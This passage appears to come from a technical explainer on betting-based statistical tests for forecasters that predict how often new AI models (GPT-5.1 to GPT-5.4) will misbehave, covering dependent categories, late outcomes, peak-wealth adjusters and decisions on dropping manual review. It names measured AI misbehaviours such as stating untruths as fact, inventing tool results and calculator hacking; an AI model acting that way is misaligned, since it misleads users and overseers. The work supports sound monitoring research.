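For the first two, the team scored each forecast with the logarithmic rule and took the difference between the simulation and its rival in each category. If neither were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either. The test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination, 512 for nine categories and about a million for twenty. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average difference favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

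After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and scoring rule. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found an error in the code for the Challenging Prompts forecasts and a mistyped baseline. The registration listed the rate at which GPT-5.2 stated untruths as fact as 74, but the correct figure was 267.7.

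| Version | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The data do not support the first hypothesis. The first comparison changed between April and the final version only because the mistyped number had made the baseline look far worse than it was. The p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they corrected the forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

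The third hypothesis did better. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a misbehaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than 10. The team's audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. This supports the hypothesis only if the audit catches any misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, and the only evidence that it does is a retrospective check in which it caught calculator hacking.

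Outsiders have to take the April blinding on trust, because the real conversations were already in OpenAI's logs by then. The team analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only after their outcomes had been available for months, and GPT-5 supplied the starting rates. The strict record therefore contains one release, and the study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates comes mostly from releases whose outcomes were already known. A forecaster who repeated the previous rates would also get a high correlation, because some categories are always far more common than others.

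### What counts as one bet

Suppose a tester ignores this for the moment and bets on all three releases, using the simpler question of whether the simulation can predict which rates will go up and which will go down. For the nine categories that have a Challenging Prompts comparison, the simulation got the direction right 7 times for GPT-5.1, 6 times for GPT-5.2 and 7 times for GPT-5.4. She bets against the coin-flip null hypothesis, as with the ten calls earlier, and stakes half her wealth.

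She can treat each category as a separate bet and multiply the results, or she can place one bet per release on the share of calls that are right. If that share is x and the stake is s, the bet multiplies her wealth by 1 + s(2x − 1).

| Release | Calls right | Separate bets | One bet per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4.27 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 4.27 | 1.28 |
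| Wealth at the end | 20 of 27 | 26 | 1.9 |

Her wealth passes the threshold of 20 with separate bets, but that result is not valid. The valid result comes from making one bet per release, which leaves her with a wealth of 1.9, hardly any evidence.

Separate bets would be valid if each call still had at most a 50% chance of being right given how the others turned out. This fails within a release because the categories share causes. Training may make a model more likely to refuse requests in general, which lowers several rates at once. The same grader scores every category, so if it is stricter on the new model's writing style, many rates rise together. An error in the simulated environment can also affect many of the forecasts.

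Suppose, as an extreme case, that all nine rates always move together, and a forecaster with no skill tosses a coin to say "up" for all nine or "down" for all nine. Each call has exactly a 50% chance of being right, but half the time all nine are right, and separate bets turn 1 into 1.5⁹ ≈ 38. The tester would therefore reject the null hypothesis after a single release with probability one half, although she meant to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm. With one bet on the share of correct calls, her wealth becomes 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, which is fair.

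The real case is milder, but GPT-5.2 comes close. The simulation forecast that all nine rates would fall, which is nearly a single call that GPT-5.2 would misbehave less than GPT-5.1. Six of them fell. The nine categories may not amount to one event, in which case the truth lies somewhere between 1.9 and 26, but nobody knows how strongly they depend on each other. The bet on the share is fair whatever the dependence, because if each call has at most a 50% chance of being right, the expected share is at most one half and the expected multiplier is at most 1.

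A better-designed bet on these calls would not help much. The null hypothesis includes the coin-tosser whose calls in a release are either all right or all wrong, and he has a perfect release half the time. A bet that is fair against him can at most double her wealth on a perfect release. Even if she stakes everything each time, four perfect releases take her wealth only to 16, so she needs five to pass 20. With a more cautious stake of 0.5 and 7 of 9 calls right each time, she needs 13 releases. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months, releasing a new model roughly every ten weeks. At that rate, 13 releases would take about two and a half years.

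The study's other figures don't shorten the wait. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but those rates can be identified only afterwards. Where it *forecast* a change that large, going by the published, rounded rates, it got the direction right in 5 of 5 categories for GPT-5.1, 1 of 3 for GPT-5.2 and 4 of 4 for GPT-5.4. One bet per release on these shares gives 1.5 × 0.83 × 1.5, which is again 1.9.

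A coin flip is also a weak baseline. Several rates rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. A rule that always forecast that a rate would reverse its last move would have been right in 11 of 18 cases over the last two releases, compared with 13 for the simulation. Nobody registered that rule, and such rules are easy to find in hindsight, but it makes 20 out of 27 look less impressive.

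A tester who wants evidence sooner could follow several developers and bet on each of their releases. She could also ask for bolder forecasts. If the baseline gives an event a 10% chance and the forecaster says it will happen, betting half her wealth on it multiplies her wealth by 5.5 when he is right, and two successes take it past 20 times its starting value. But the baseline's 10% has to be defensible, and it is hard to know how often rare events happen from so few past releases.

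### Why 700,000 conversations are not 700,000 tests

The tester could instead bet on every sampled conversation. For each category, the forecaster and the baseline both give a probability that a reply contains misbehaviour, and she multiplies the likelihood ratios over all replies. After N replies her wealth is exp(N × d), where d is the baseline's average logarithmic score minus the forecaster's.

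For sexual content, the baseline predicted a rate of 88.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 92.1, but the actual rate was 110.2. Both predictions were well short, the simulation's by slightly less. The value of d is only 0.0000075, but over 700,000 replies that gives a wealth of about 190. This is more than nine times the threshold of 20, even though the difference between the two predictions is too small to matter in practice.

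Larger differences produce extreme wealth values. The wealth is about 10²⁹⁶ in the simulation's favour on inventing tool results, and about 10⁻³⁰³ on stating untruths as fact. The product over all 20 categories is 10⁻¹⁹⁶ for the final version of the forecasts. It was 10⁴⁷⁶ before the mistyped baseline was corrected, so fixing one typing error turned overwhelming evidence for the forecaster into overwhelming evidence against him.

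All the replies in a category test the same forecast, so these figures don't measure skill. The forecaster stated one rate for sexual content, and from 700,000 replies the tester can estimate the real rate very precisely and see that he was a little closer than the baseline on this occasion. The tester can't learn from those replies whether he will be closer next time, because that depends on things that differ from one release to the next, such as how well the simulated environment matches the real one.

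The likelihood ratio is also fair only if the baseline's rate applies independently to every reply. Williams and colleagues found that rates drift from week to week even when the model stays the same. In the median category, this drift was larger than the change between one model and the next.

The right unit depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about one model's average performance, each question can be a unit. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates how many questions in a fixed set a new model would get right. The method uses earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model is likely to get wrong, chooses questions accordingly, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. It assumes that the model's success on one question is independent of its success on another. Choosing questions uniformly at random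 sometimes worked better than the paper's more elaborate rules. The method could let an evaluator estimate a new model's rate by grading fewer replies, but that estimate would still add only one outcome to the forecaster's record.

### Blocks of dependent items

If the tester knows that some groups of outcomes are independent of each other, she can take a middle course between one bet per category and one bet per release by betting on each group separately and averaging within it.

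Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, apply continuous testing to leaderboards, which rank AI models by their average score on a fixed set of questions. Scores vary from run to run, so a model can come top by luck, and people look at leaderboards after every update. Their method, BB-EDGE, runs all the models through the whole benchmark repeatedly, and after each run it lists the pairs of models where the evidence is strong enough to call one better than the other. The chance that it ever makes a false call is at most 5%.

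Some questions in a benchmark belong together, such as successive turns of one dialogue. BB-EDGE groups them into blocks before the runs begin. For two models, let Y be the average difference in score within a block, rescaled so that 0 means a total defeat, 0.5 a tie and 1 a total victory. Let Ŷ be a guess at Y based on earlier runs. Each block multiplies the wealth by

exp(λ(Y − 0.5) − ψ(λ)(Y − Ŷ)²), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

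and λ plays the part of the stake. The first term rewards an advantage. The second charges for surprise, so predictable results accumulate evidence faster.

More blocks give more evidence. With GPT-5.4's 7 right calls out of 9, λ = 0.5 and Ŷ = 0.5, this formula multiplies wealth by 1.13 if the release is counted as one block and by 2.26 if it is counted as nine. The second figure is valid only if the nine categories are independent, and Gao and colleagues warn that nobody can establish this from the table of scores alone. Even runs with different random seeds may depend on each other if they share a cache or a grader. If the design doesn't justify independence, the fallback is to treat the whole run as one block. The tester can't try several groupings and keep the one that gives the best result.

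She also can't stake more on the blocks where she expects to win. Suppose model A is 20 points ahead of model B on half of the benchmark and 20 points behind on the other half. The null hypothesis that they are equal on average is true, but a tester who bets only on the first half will still greatly increase her wealth. Gao and colleagues prove that each stake has to be proportional to the block's share of the benchmark. Likewise, a tester whose claim about a release concerns the average over 20 categories has to give them equal stakes, even if she has noticed that the forecaster is good at predicting invented tool results.

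BB-EDGE was compared with a method that treats every question as independent. In simulations with 10 models and 100 questions, that method stayed within the 5% error limit when its assumption held, but could exceed it when questions within a block depended on each other or when a model's advantage varied from question to question. In another test, 20 runs of a single real model were split at random into two groups of ten and compared as if they came from different models. Any declared winner in this test is false, and the method that assumes independence declared more winners than BB-EDGE did.

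Treating everything as one block makes the test slower to reach a conclusion. On a benchmark for using tools, BB-EDGE identified the best four of ten models after 4 runs, while the one-block version still hadn't done so after 20. Leaderboard testers can accept a slower test because they can run the benchmark again, but nobody can rerun the release of GPT-5.4. The BB-EDGE guarantee also covers only the benchmark it was run on, not how a model, let alone a forecaster, will do elsewhere.

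### Outcomes that arrive late

So far each outcome has been known before the next forecast. For GPT-5.4, the team counted misbehaviour from the 7th to the 21st day after release. GPT-5.2 came out about four weeks after GPT-5.1, so the same count for GPT-5.1 would have finished just in time for the GPT-5.2 forecast. An evaluator who needs three months of data, perhaps because she counts complaints and users are slow to make them, would have had to forecast GPT-5.2 before she knew the outcome for GPT-5.1.

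Multiplying wealth across two bets isn't valid if the forecaster makes the second call before the first outcome is known. Under the null hypothesis, a call has at most a 50% chance of being right given what was known when the forecaster made it. But the two outcomes may share a cause that nobody could see at the time, such as a change in who uses ChatGPT during the three months. If they always come out the same way, multiplying the two bets counts one outcome twice.

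Henzi and Ziegel solve this by splitting the record into interleaved sequences. If the lag is two, each outcome arrives only after one more forecast has been made. The tester then divides her money equally between two pots, betting one on odd-numbered releases and the other on even-numbered releases. Within each pot, every outcome is known before the next bet, so she can validly multiply the returns. Her total wealth grows by the average of the two pots' growth factors. A lag of h requires h pots.

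Suppose the shares of right calls over six releases are 7, 6, 7, 7, 6 and 7 out of 9. Without a lag, betting once per release at a stake of 0.5 would leave her with 3.6. With a lag of two, each pot covers only three releases and holds 1.9. The average is therefore also 1.9, which is as much evidence as three releases would give her without a lag. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the betting test also lost power as the lag grew from one to three, and it lost more than the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test did.

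Stopping is also more complicated, because some bets are still open when the tester decides to stop. She can't withdraw them, since she fixed their stakes in advance. She has two honest options. She can place no more bets, wait for the open ones to be settled, and report her wealth then. Or, to make her claim at once, she can check whether her wealth would still be at least 20 if the open bets went as badly as possible. Each pot has at most one open bet, so the average across pots can shrink at most by the worst single multiplier. With open stakes of 0.5, that multiplier is 0.5, so the threshold rises from 20 to 40. With stakes of 0.2, it rises to 25. If she has staked all of a pot, she can't stop early by this rule.

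Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, use a threshold that depends only on the lag, which they take from Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel. Ville's inequality limits how often each single pot ever reaches 20, but it doesn't hold for their average when outcomes overlap. For a lag k of two or more, the corrected threshold is e × ln(k)/α, with e = 2.718. For a 5% false alarm rate this gives:

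| Lag | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 59.7 |
| 4 | 75.4 |

With 7 of 9 calls right every time and a stake of 0.5, the tester needs 13 releases when outcomes arrive promptly, and 30 with a lag of two and a threshold of 37.7. Shortening the measuring period is often better than accepting a longer lag, even if she counts fewer incidents. Allen and colleagues add that if she runs several tests and would claim success on any of them, the simplest remedy is to multiply the threshold by the number of tests.

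The same idea works when outcomes arrive out of order, for example when one developer publishes its figures sooner than another. The tester fixes the number of pots at the start and places each new bet from a pot that has no open bet. If every pot has an open bet, she doesn't bet on that release. She also needs a deadline for every outcome, because developers may be slower to publish bad figures than good ones, and her wealth would look better than it should while the bad ones were missing. An outcome that misses the deadline should count as the worst result for the forecaster.

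When outcomes are late, the baseline should be the rate of the latest model measured when the forecast was filed.

### Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet

Forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence than forecasts for GPT-5.4 because a team that already has the outcomes can adjust its method to fit them. The team may do this without noticing, by fixing whatever made its old forecasts wrong. A study of a related problem gives some idea of how often results tuned on one model hold for the next.

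Researchers who use AI models to label data can rewrite the instructions until the model gives the labels they want. Ordinary preregistration doesn't stop this, since they can try everything out on the model before they register. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register the whole analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

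One study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and none were. In the second, they had to say which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, and the later day was lower half the time. The researchers tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models from four developers, and counted a "hack" whenever the share of wrong or slanted labels crossed a fixed threshold. Hacks failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

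Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the 7 hacks that had worked on the previous model, 6 failed on Grok 4.20. But all seven tests concern a single release, so they are closer to one observation than to seven independent ones.

The diary figures also need caution because the threshold was 53 correct labels out of 100, which a model guessing at random reaches about 31% of the time. By chance alone, about 69% of such hacks would fail on the next attempt, close to the observed 73%. Most of these hacks were probably lucky runs. The result is still useful for judging a forecaster, since testing on a new model is meant to expose lucky runs.

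Their advice on registration applies directly to forecasting. The researcher has to define which models count so precisely that a stranger could decide whether any new release qualifies. This is hard because developers add and retire whole families of models. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the families, setting checkable conditions such as price or a minimum benchmark score, and saying what happens if a new family appears. If the rule covers several developers, the wait for the next model is short. Someone who registered on a random day in their study period would have waited 14.5 days on average. With a single developer, the wait is longer and the next model is likely to resemble the last one more closely.

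### A procedure from registration to update

An evaluator who tests a forecaster across releases should write down in advance the claim, the scoring rule and the other choices that any test requires. AI models require some further decisions, which are easiest to follow in chronological order.

1. **Say which releases count.** The rule should name the developers, the products and the versions, and it should cover models that come out under a new name and updates that come out under the old one. Every release that meets the rule goes on the record, including the ones where the forecaster would rather not have made a forecast.

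2. **Choose the unit, the lag and the stake.** One bet per release is the safe default. A finer unit needs a written reason why the blocks are independent. The longest delay she expects determines the number of pots and the threshold.

3. **File the forecasts before the release.** The filing should include the graders, the measuring period and the baseline figures, which a program should copy from the original data, given what one mistyped number did to OpenAI's results. It should also carry the exact hour and time zone. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on 6 March and state that this was before the release of GPT-5.4, while Thomas and colleagues date the release to 5 March. A time difference could explain this, but a reader shouldn't have to guess.

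4. **Keep later improvements apart.** If the forecaster improves the method after the release, the new forecasts can go on file as a separate record with its own money. The version on file at the moment of release is the one that counts for the original claim.

5. **Let someone else hold the outcomes.** The person who counts the misbehaviour shouldn't be the forecaster, and should release the figures on the date in the filing. The sample need not be enormous. With 700,000 replies, chance error in a rate of 35 per 100,000 is about 6%. With 100,000 replies it is about 17%, which is small next to a typical forecasting error of 1.75-fold.

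6. **Turn the release into one number.** She works out the share x of categories in which the forecaster was closer than the baseline, counting a tie as half, and multiplies the pot by 1 + s(2x − 1).

7. **Update and compare.** She averages the pots and checks the result against the threshold for the lag. If she finds a mistake in the data after seeing the outcomes, she publishes the wealth with and without the correction.

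8. **Set the next stake and the next baseline.** Both may use everything learned so far, and both go on file before the next model comes out.

An outside evaluator can do most of this without the developer's data, but cannot count the outcomes. Williams and colleagues also simulated their models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75, but about 64% of the time they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. The real rates after release come from private conversations, so the developer has to publish those rates or let an auditor measure them.

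For GPT-5.4, the test uses the April forecasts because the results for the March version appear only as averages. The simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, which multiplies the evaluator's wealth by 1.05 at a stake of 0.5. She might want a 21-fold miss to count for more than a narrow one. If she instead scores each category by how much closer one forecast was than the other, capped at a factor of two, the multiplier is 1.03.

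## Reporting the result while the record is still growing

People will ask an evaluator how the forecaster is doing long before the record is complete, and what she can claim depends on which number she reports. Suppose she follows several developers, and the forecaster predicts whether each new model will misbehave more or less often than its predecessor. Her null hypothesis is that the forecaster's average chance of being right has never been above 50%. She starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes 20% of her current wealth on each call, so a right call multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. After 31 calls, 25 of them right, her wealth peaks at 25. Only 12 of the next 30 calls are right, and her wealth falls to 4.

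| | After 31 calls | After 61 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls right | 25 (81%) | 37 (61%) |
| Current wealth | 25 | 4.0 |
| Highest wealth so far | 25 | 25 |
| Anytime-valid p-value | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lower bound on the average success rate | 51% | 43% |

The current wealth is an e-value, so a second team that tests the same claim on new outcomes can multiply it by their own e-value.

The anytime-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, here 1/25. By Ville's inequality, a forecaster with no edge has at most a 4% chance of ever taking her wealth that high. She had set her threshold at 20, so when her wealth passed 20 she rejected, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that the forecaster was never better than a coin. The 30 poor calls that followed don't cancel the rejection. She may say that the forecaster's average was above 50% at some point in the first 31 calls, but she can't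 conclude from this that it still is.

The last row comes from a 95% confidence sequence, in which the 95% guarantee covers all the intervals at once. Choe and Ramdas built theirs for the average difference in score between two forecasters. In the simplest version for a success rate, the lower bound after n calls is the observed rate minus 0.05 minus 7.5/n. More refined versions keep narrowing as the record grows. The bound remains valid if the forecaster's skill changes, because it applies to the average success rate up to each date. After 61 calls it is below 50%, so she can no longer say that the forecaster has beaten a coin over the whole record. If she assumed that the skill was constant, every interval would have to contain the same number, and she could keep the highest lower bound so far, 51%. That assumption is hard to defend for a forecaster whose success rate fell from 81% to 40%.

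### An advantage, or a useful one

A wealth of 25 doesn't show how large a forecaster's advantage is. A forecaster who is right 53% of the time would also raise her wealth to 25, in about 1,800 calls at the best stake.

Suppose the developer will rely on the forecaster only if it is right more than 60% of the time. The evaluator needs a separate bet against the hypothesis that the forecaster is right at most 60% of the time on average. A bet that multiplies her wealth by 1.16 after a right call and by 0.76 after a wrong one is fair at 60%, because 0.6 × 1.16 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 1. On the same record, her wealth from this bet is 7.9 after 31 calls and 0.3 after 61, and it never reaches 20. She has evidence that the forecaster was better than a coin for a while, but not that it ever met the developer's 60% requirement.

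Gao and colleagues allow for this in their leaderboards. The organiser sets a margin in advance, and the leaderboard lists one model above another only if the evidence shows a lead larger than the margin. If the evidence doesn't show such a lead for either model, the pair stays unresolved.

### Why the peak is not an e-value

The evaluator can't quote the 25 as the strength of her evidence. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) show why with a game in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*. A player starts with 1 and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin. Half the time she loses the first toss, and her peak is 1. A quarter of the time she loses the second, and her peak is 2. An eighth of the time she loses the third, and her peak is 4, and so on. Each of these cases adds one half to the expected peak, which is 6 after ten tosses and grows without limit. Her expected current wealth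 stays at 1.

High peaks are still rare enough for a valid p-value, but a few are so large that the expected value of the peak exceeds 1, the maximum for an e-value.

An adjuster is a function that shrinks the peak enough to make it an e-value. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) lists several. The simplest takes the square root and subtracts 1, which turns her peak of 25 into 4. Her current wealth happens to be 4 too, but the adjusted peak would still be 4 if her wealth had fallen to 0.1.

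To see why this works, suppose she had split her money at the start into four equal pots with targets of 5, 10, 20 and 40. Each pot bets as before until it has multiplied by its target, then stops. If a single pot holding all her money would have peaked at 25 times its starting value, the first three pots have reached their targets and stopped, so her total can't fall below (5 + 10 + 20)/4 = 8.75 times what she started with. Her total is an average of fair bets, so it is an e-value. She gets the square-root adjuster by spreading her money over every possible target above 1, with smaller shares for higher targets, and counting only the pots that have stopped.

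Her shares have to add up to no more than 1, which limits how generous an adjuster can be. Shafer and colleagues proved that an increasing function f is valid exactly when

∫ f(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, with x running from 1 to infinity.

The factor 1/x² is the probability density of the peak in the worst case, where the chance of a peak of at least x is exactly 1/x. For f(x) = √x − 1 the integral is 2 − 1 = 1, the largest value allowed. For the unadjusted peak, f(x) = x, the integral is infinite.

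Other adjusters suit larger peaks. Choe and Ramdas use (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)² by default, which turns a peak of 25 into only 2.0 but a peak of a million into about 5,200, where the square-root adjuster gives 999. The evaluator has to pick an adjuster before she sees the data. She can report a weighted average of the current wealth and the adjusted peak if she fixes the weights beforehand, but she can't report whichever of the two is larger.

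High wealth can collapse even though the forecaster has not changed. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin that landed heads 63% of the time, and bet against a fair coin as if the rate were 75%, a stake of 0.5. At 63% that stake neither gains nor loses in the long run. The wealth rose as high as 7.3 × 10¹⁵ and ended at 2.2. Their adjuster, 0.1 × x^0.9, applied to the peak wealth, still gave 1.9 × 10¹³ at the end. That was the better summary, since the coin was biased throughout.

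### Changes made after the outcomes

The guarantee holds whenever the evaluator decides to stop, but not if she chooses the starting point afterwards. A coin-flipping forecaster will eventually get eight calls right in a row, after 510 calls on average. An evaluator who then dismisses the earlier calls as a trial period and counts from the first of the eight, at a stake of 0.5, will report a wealth of 25.6.

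There may be a good reason for a later start, for example if the forecaster really did improve. The evaluator can allow for this by dividing her money in advance among several possible starting dates and betting each share only from its date on. Suppose she chooses ten dates, at calls 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91, and stakes 0.2. The forecaster gets 5 of every 10 calls right for the first 30 calls, then 8 of every 10 for the next 30. After 60 calls, the share that started at call 31 has grown by a factor of 20.8, so someone who picked that date in hindsight would claim a rejection. The average factor over all ten shares, including the four she hasn't started betting, is 7.7. Betting all the money from call 1 would have given 11.3.

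The average is always at least a tenth of what the best date would have earned. She has to fix the number of dates at the outset and include the idle money in the average. If she averaged only over the dates that had already passed, the shares would change as the record grew, and the validity of the result would depend on when she stopped.

Changing the stake in hindsight can distort the result more. She could say that she should have staked 0.61 on each of the first 31 calls and nothing since, which would have left her with a wealth of about 520 instead of 4.

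Regrading past calls can inflate her wealth, even though it looks more innocent. Every wrong call that she regrades as right multiplies her wealth by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If she looks again at the 24 misses and decides that 4 were really hits, her wealth goes from 4.0 to 20.3. She might be right about all four, but she would have to check the 37 hits just as carefully, and ideally the person checking wouldn't know what the forecaster said. She can safely apply a new grading rule or baseline to calls whose outcomes nobody knows yet. If she changes the baseline, the claim becomes that the forecaster beat whichever baseline was in force at the time of each call.

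### Testing several forecasters

If ten forecasters with no edge are each tested with a threshold of 20 and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. Multiplying the threshold by the number of tests, as before, raises it to 200 and keeps that chance to at most 5%. She doesn't need this correction if she named the forecaster she cared about beforehand and makes no claim about the others.

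Suppose the ten forecasters have wealths of 170, 110, 70, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. None reaches 200. The leaderboards of Gao and colleagues use a less conservative correction called direct e-Holm, in which a forecaster passes if averaging its wealth with those of any group of the others always gives at least 20. The group that lowers the leader's average most is the bottom seven, whose wealths total 20. The average of all eight is 190/8 = 23.8, so the leader passes. The same calculation for the forecaster at 110 gives 130/8 = 16.3, so it doesn't pass.

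The e-BH rule allows some false passes but limits their expected share of all passes. With ten forecasters and a 5% limit, it compares the largest wealth with 200, the second largest with 200/2 = 100, the third with 200/3 = 67, and so on. It passes every forecaster down to the last one whose wealth reaches its threshold. Here the third does (70 against 67) and all the later ones fall short, so the top three pass. That is good enough for a shortlist, but someone about to rely on a single forecaster should want the stricter guarantee.

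### Evaluators who see different things

Two evaluators may follow the same forecaster with different information. For example, an auditor inside the company might see each outcome as it arrives, while an outside researcher sees only what the company publishes. Because they bet on the same outcomes, anyone combining their wealths has to average them instead of multiplying, and even the average can fail to be valid evidence against the forecaster when their information differs.

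Suppose the company publishes outcomes two at a time, and the researcher stakes 0.5 on each call. The auditor already knows how the first call of the next pair turned out. If it was wrong, the auditor quotes the researcher's wealth today. If it was right, the auditor waits for publication and quotes it then. With a coin-flipping forecaster, the quoted wealth is unchanged half the time and grows by a factor of 1.5 on average the other half, so the average factor is 1.25. The average exceeds 1 even though the bets were fair, because the auditor chose when to quote the wealth using information the researcher didn't have.

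Choe and Ramdas measured this effect in a test of whether a sequence of zeros and ones is random. The test uses only scores computed from the data, but they stopped it when the data showed five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 random sequences, the e-value averaged 1.39 when they stopped, whereas a valid e-value would average at most 1. After they adjusted the e-value's running maximum, the average was 0.60.

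Their general remedy is to adjust first and then average. If the auditor sees everything the researcher sees, the auditor's current wealth can go into the average unchanged, and only the researcher's peak needs adjusting. For example, if the auditor's wealth is 9 and the researcher's peaked at 16, the combined evidence is (9 + √16 − 1)/2 = 6. If each sees something the other doesn't, both need adjusting. Choe and Ramdas also prove that any increasing function that makes this adjustment correctly for every possible peak must be an adjuster, so methods based on the peak always lose some evidence.

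The p-value of 1 over the peak needs no such correction. The chance that the researcher's wealth ever reaches 20 does not depend on who is watching, so if either evaluator rejects at a threshold fixed beforehand, the rejection remains valid for a reader who has seen both sets of data.

Late outcomes raise the same problem, because the interleaved pots update at different times. The raised thresholds for late outcomes give a valid rejection but not an e-value. An evaluator who wants an e-value without waiting for open bets to settle can adjust each pot's peak and average the results.

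### Choosing the level after seeing the data

A tester who fixed her level at 5% and then gets a p-value of 0.008 can't claim to have rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2022) argues that someone making a decision has no straightforward way to use the fact that a p-value is well below the level, but can use the additional evidence when it is measured by an e-value.

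Suppose a developer is about to release a model for which the forecaster predicts little misbehaviour. The developer could save money by checking the model less. The loss this might cause depends on whether the forecaster is reliable, so the null hypothesis is that the forecaster is right at most 60% of the time. The developer will accept an expected loss of 1 unit if that hypothesis is true.

| Option | Loss if the forecaster can't be relied on | Wealth needed |
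|---|---|---|
| Keep all manual review | 0 | none |
| Skip review for one kind of misbehaviour | 20 | 20 |
| Skip review for every kind | 100 | 100 |
| Also skip the gradual rollout | 500 | 500 |

If the only alternative were to skip one review, a 5% test would be enough, because 5% of 20 is 1. With more options, the developer might take the boldest one for which the loss times the p-value is at most 1. Grünwald uses the same figures in an example about vaccination policy. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is between 1% and 5% with probability 4%, between 0.2% and 1% with probability 0.8%, and below 0.2% with probability 0.2%. The expected loss is therefore 0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6, more than twice what the developer agreed to accept.

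The options may also depend on the result. After a strong result, managers may propose only bold plans, and nobody can say what they would have proposed after a weak one. In one such example from Grünwald, the expected loss is 3, and it can grow without limit as the number of options increases.

Grünwald's solution is to take the boldest option whose loss is at most the e-value times the acceptable loss. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected e-value is at most 1, so the expected loss is at most the acceptable loss, no matter who drew up the options or when. He also shows that, under mild conditions, every rule that keeps this guarantee and can't be improved on amounts to using some e-value in this way.

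The e-value has to be the current wealth or an adjusted peak. Suppose the wealth against "at most 60%" once reached 30 but was 4 on the day of the decision. The developer should then keep all its reviews. It could still skip one if it had committed, before the first call, to doing so as soon as the wealth reached 20. Under the null hypothesis, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a later fall would not invalidate that decision.

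The rule's protection depends on the loss figures. A manager who sees a wealth of 30 and then changes the estimated loss for skipping every review from 100 to 30 removes that protection. The rule also limits losses only when the forecaster is unreliable, and it doesn't count losses from unnecessary reviews.

### A model report

For the record of 61 calls, a complete report could be this short:

1. The record contains 61 calls, one for each release that met our filed rule, and 37 were right. Two more calls await outcomes.
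2. We tested the claim that the forecaster has never been right more than 50% of the time on average. We staked 0.2 on every call, starting with the first.
3. Our wealth against this claim is now 4.0.
4. It peaked at 25 after call 31 (anytime-valid p = 0.04), so we rejected the claim at the 5% level we had filed.
5. The success rate is 61% over the whole record, with a 95% lower bound of 43%. After call 31 it was 81%, with a lower bound of 51%.
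6. Our wealth against "right at most 60% of the time", the claim that matters for dropping manual review, is 0.3. We don't recommend dropping it.
7. We tested no other forecasters.
8. We have changed no rules or grades since the first call. The forecaster disputes two misses, and counting them as hits would raise the wealth in line 3 to 9.0.

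## Noticing when a good record no longer applies

A forecaster can earn a good record and then get worse, perhaps because a developer changes how it trains its models. The evaluator may take a long time to notice, because her wealth and the forecaster's average advantage both depend on the whole record, so old successes offset new failures.

Suppose she places one bet per release at a stake of 0.5. For 18 releases the forecaster is closer than the baseline in about three-quarters of the categories, and her wealth rises to 60. The baseline is then closer in every category for two releases in a row. Each complete miss halves her wealth, leaving 15. Over all 20 releases, the forecaster has still been closer in about 68% of categories. The weak null concerns the average so far, so it still looks false, even though the forecaster may now be worse than the baseline. The average would fall to one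 half only after about nine complete misses in a row.

The fall from 60 to 15 is a warning, but to show a decline she needs the separate pot for distrust. At a stake of 0.5, each complete miss multiplies this pot by 1.5. Starting from 1, it holds 17.1 after seven complete misses in a row and 25.6 after eight, so she needs eight to pass 20. At five releases a year, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, eight releases take more than a year and a half. If the decline is milder, with the baseline closer in three-quarters of the categories, she needs 14 releases, or nearly three years.

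The pot also has to be fresh. If she had been betting on a decline since the first release, the 18 good releases would have shrunk her pot to about 0.005, and she would need 21 complete misses to bring it to 20. But she can't wait for the first miss and then count it in a new pot as if she had started that pot just before the miss.

### Opening a new bet at every release

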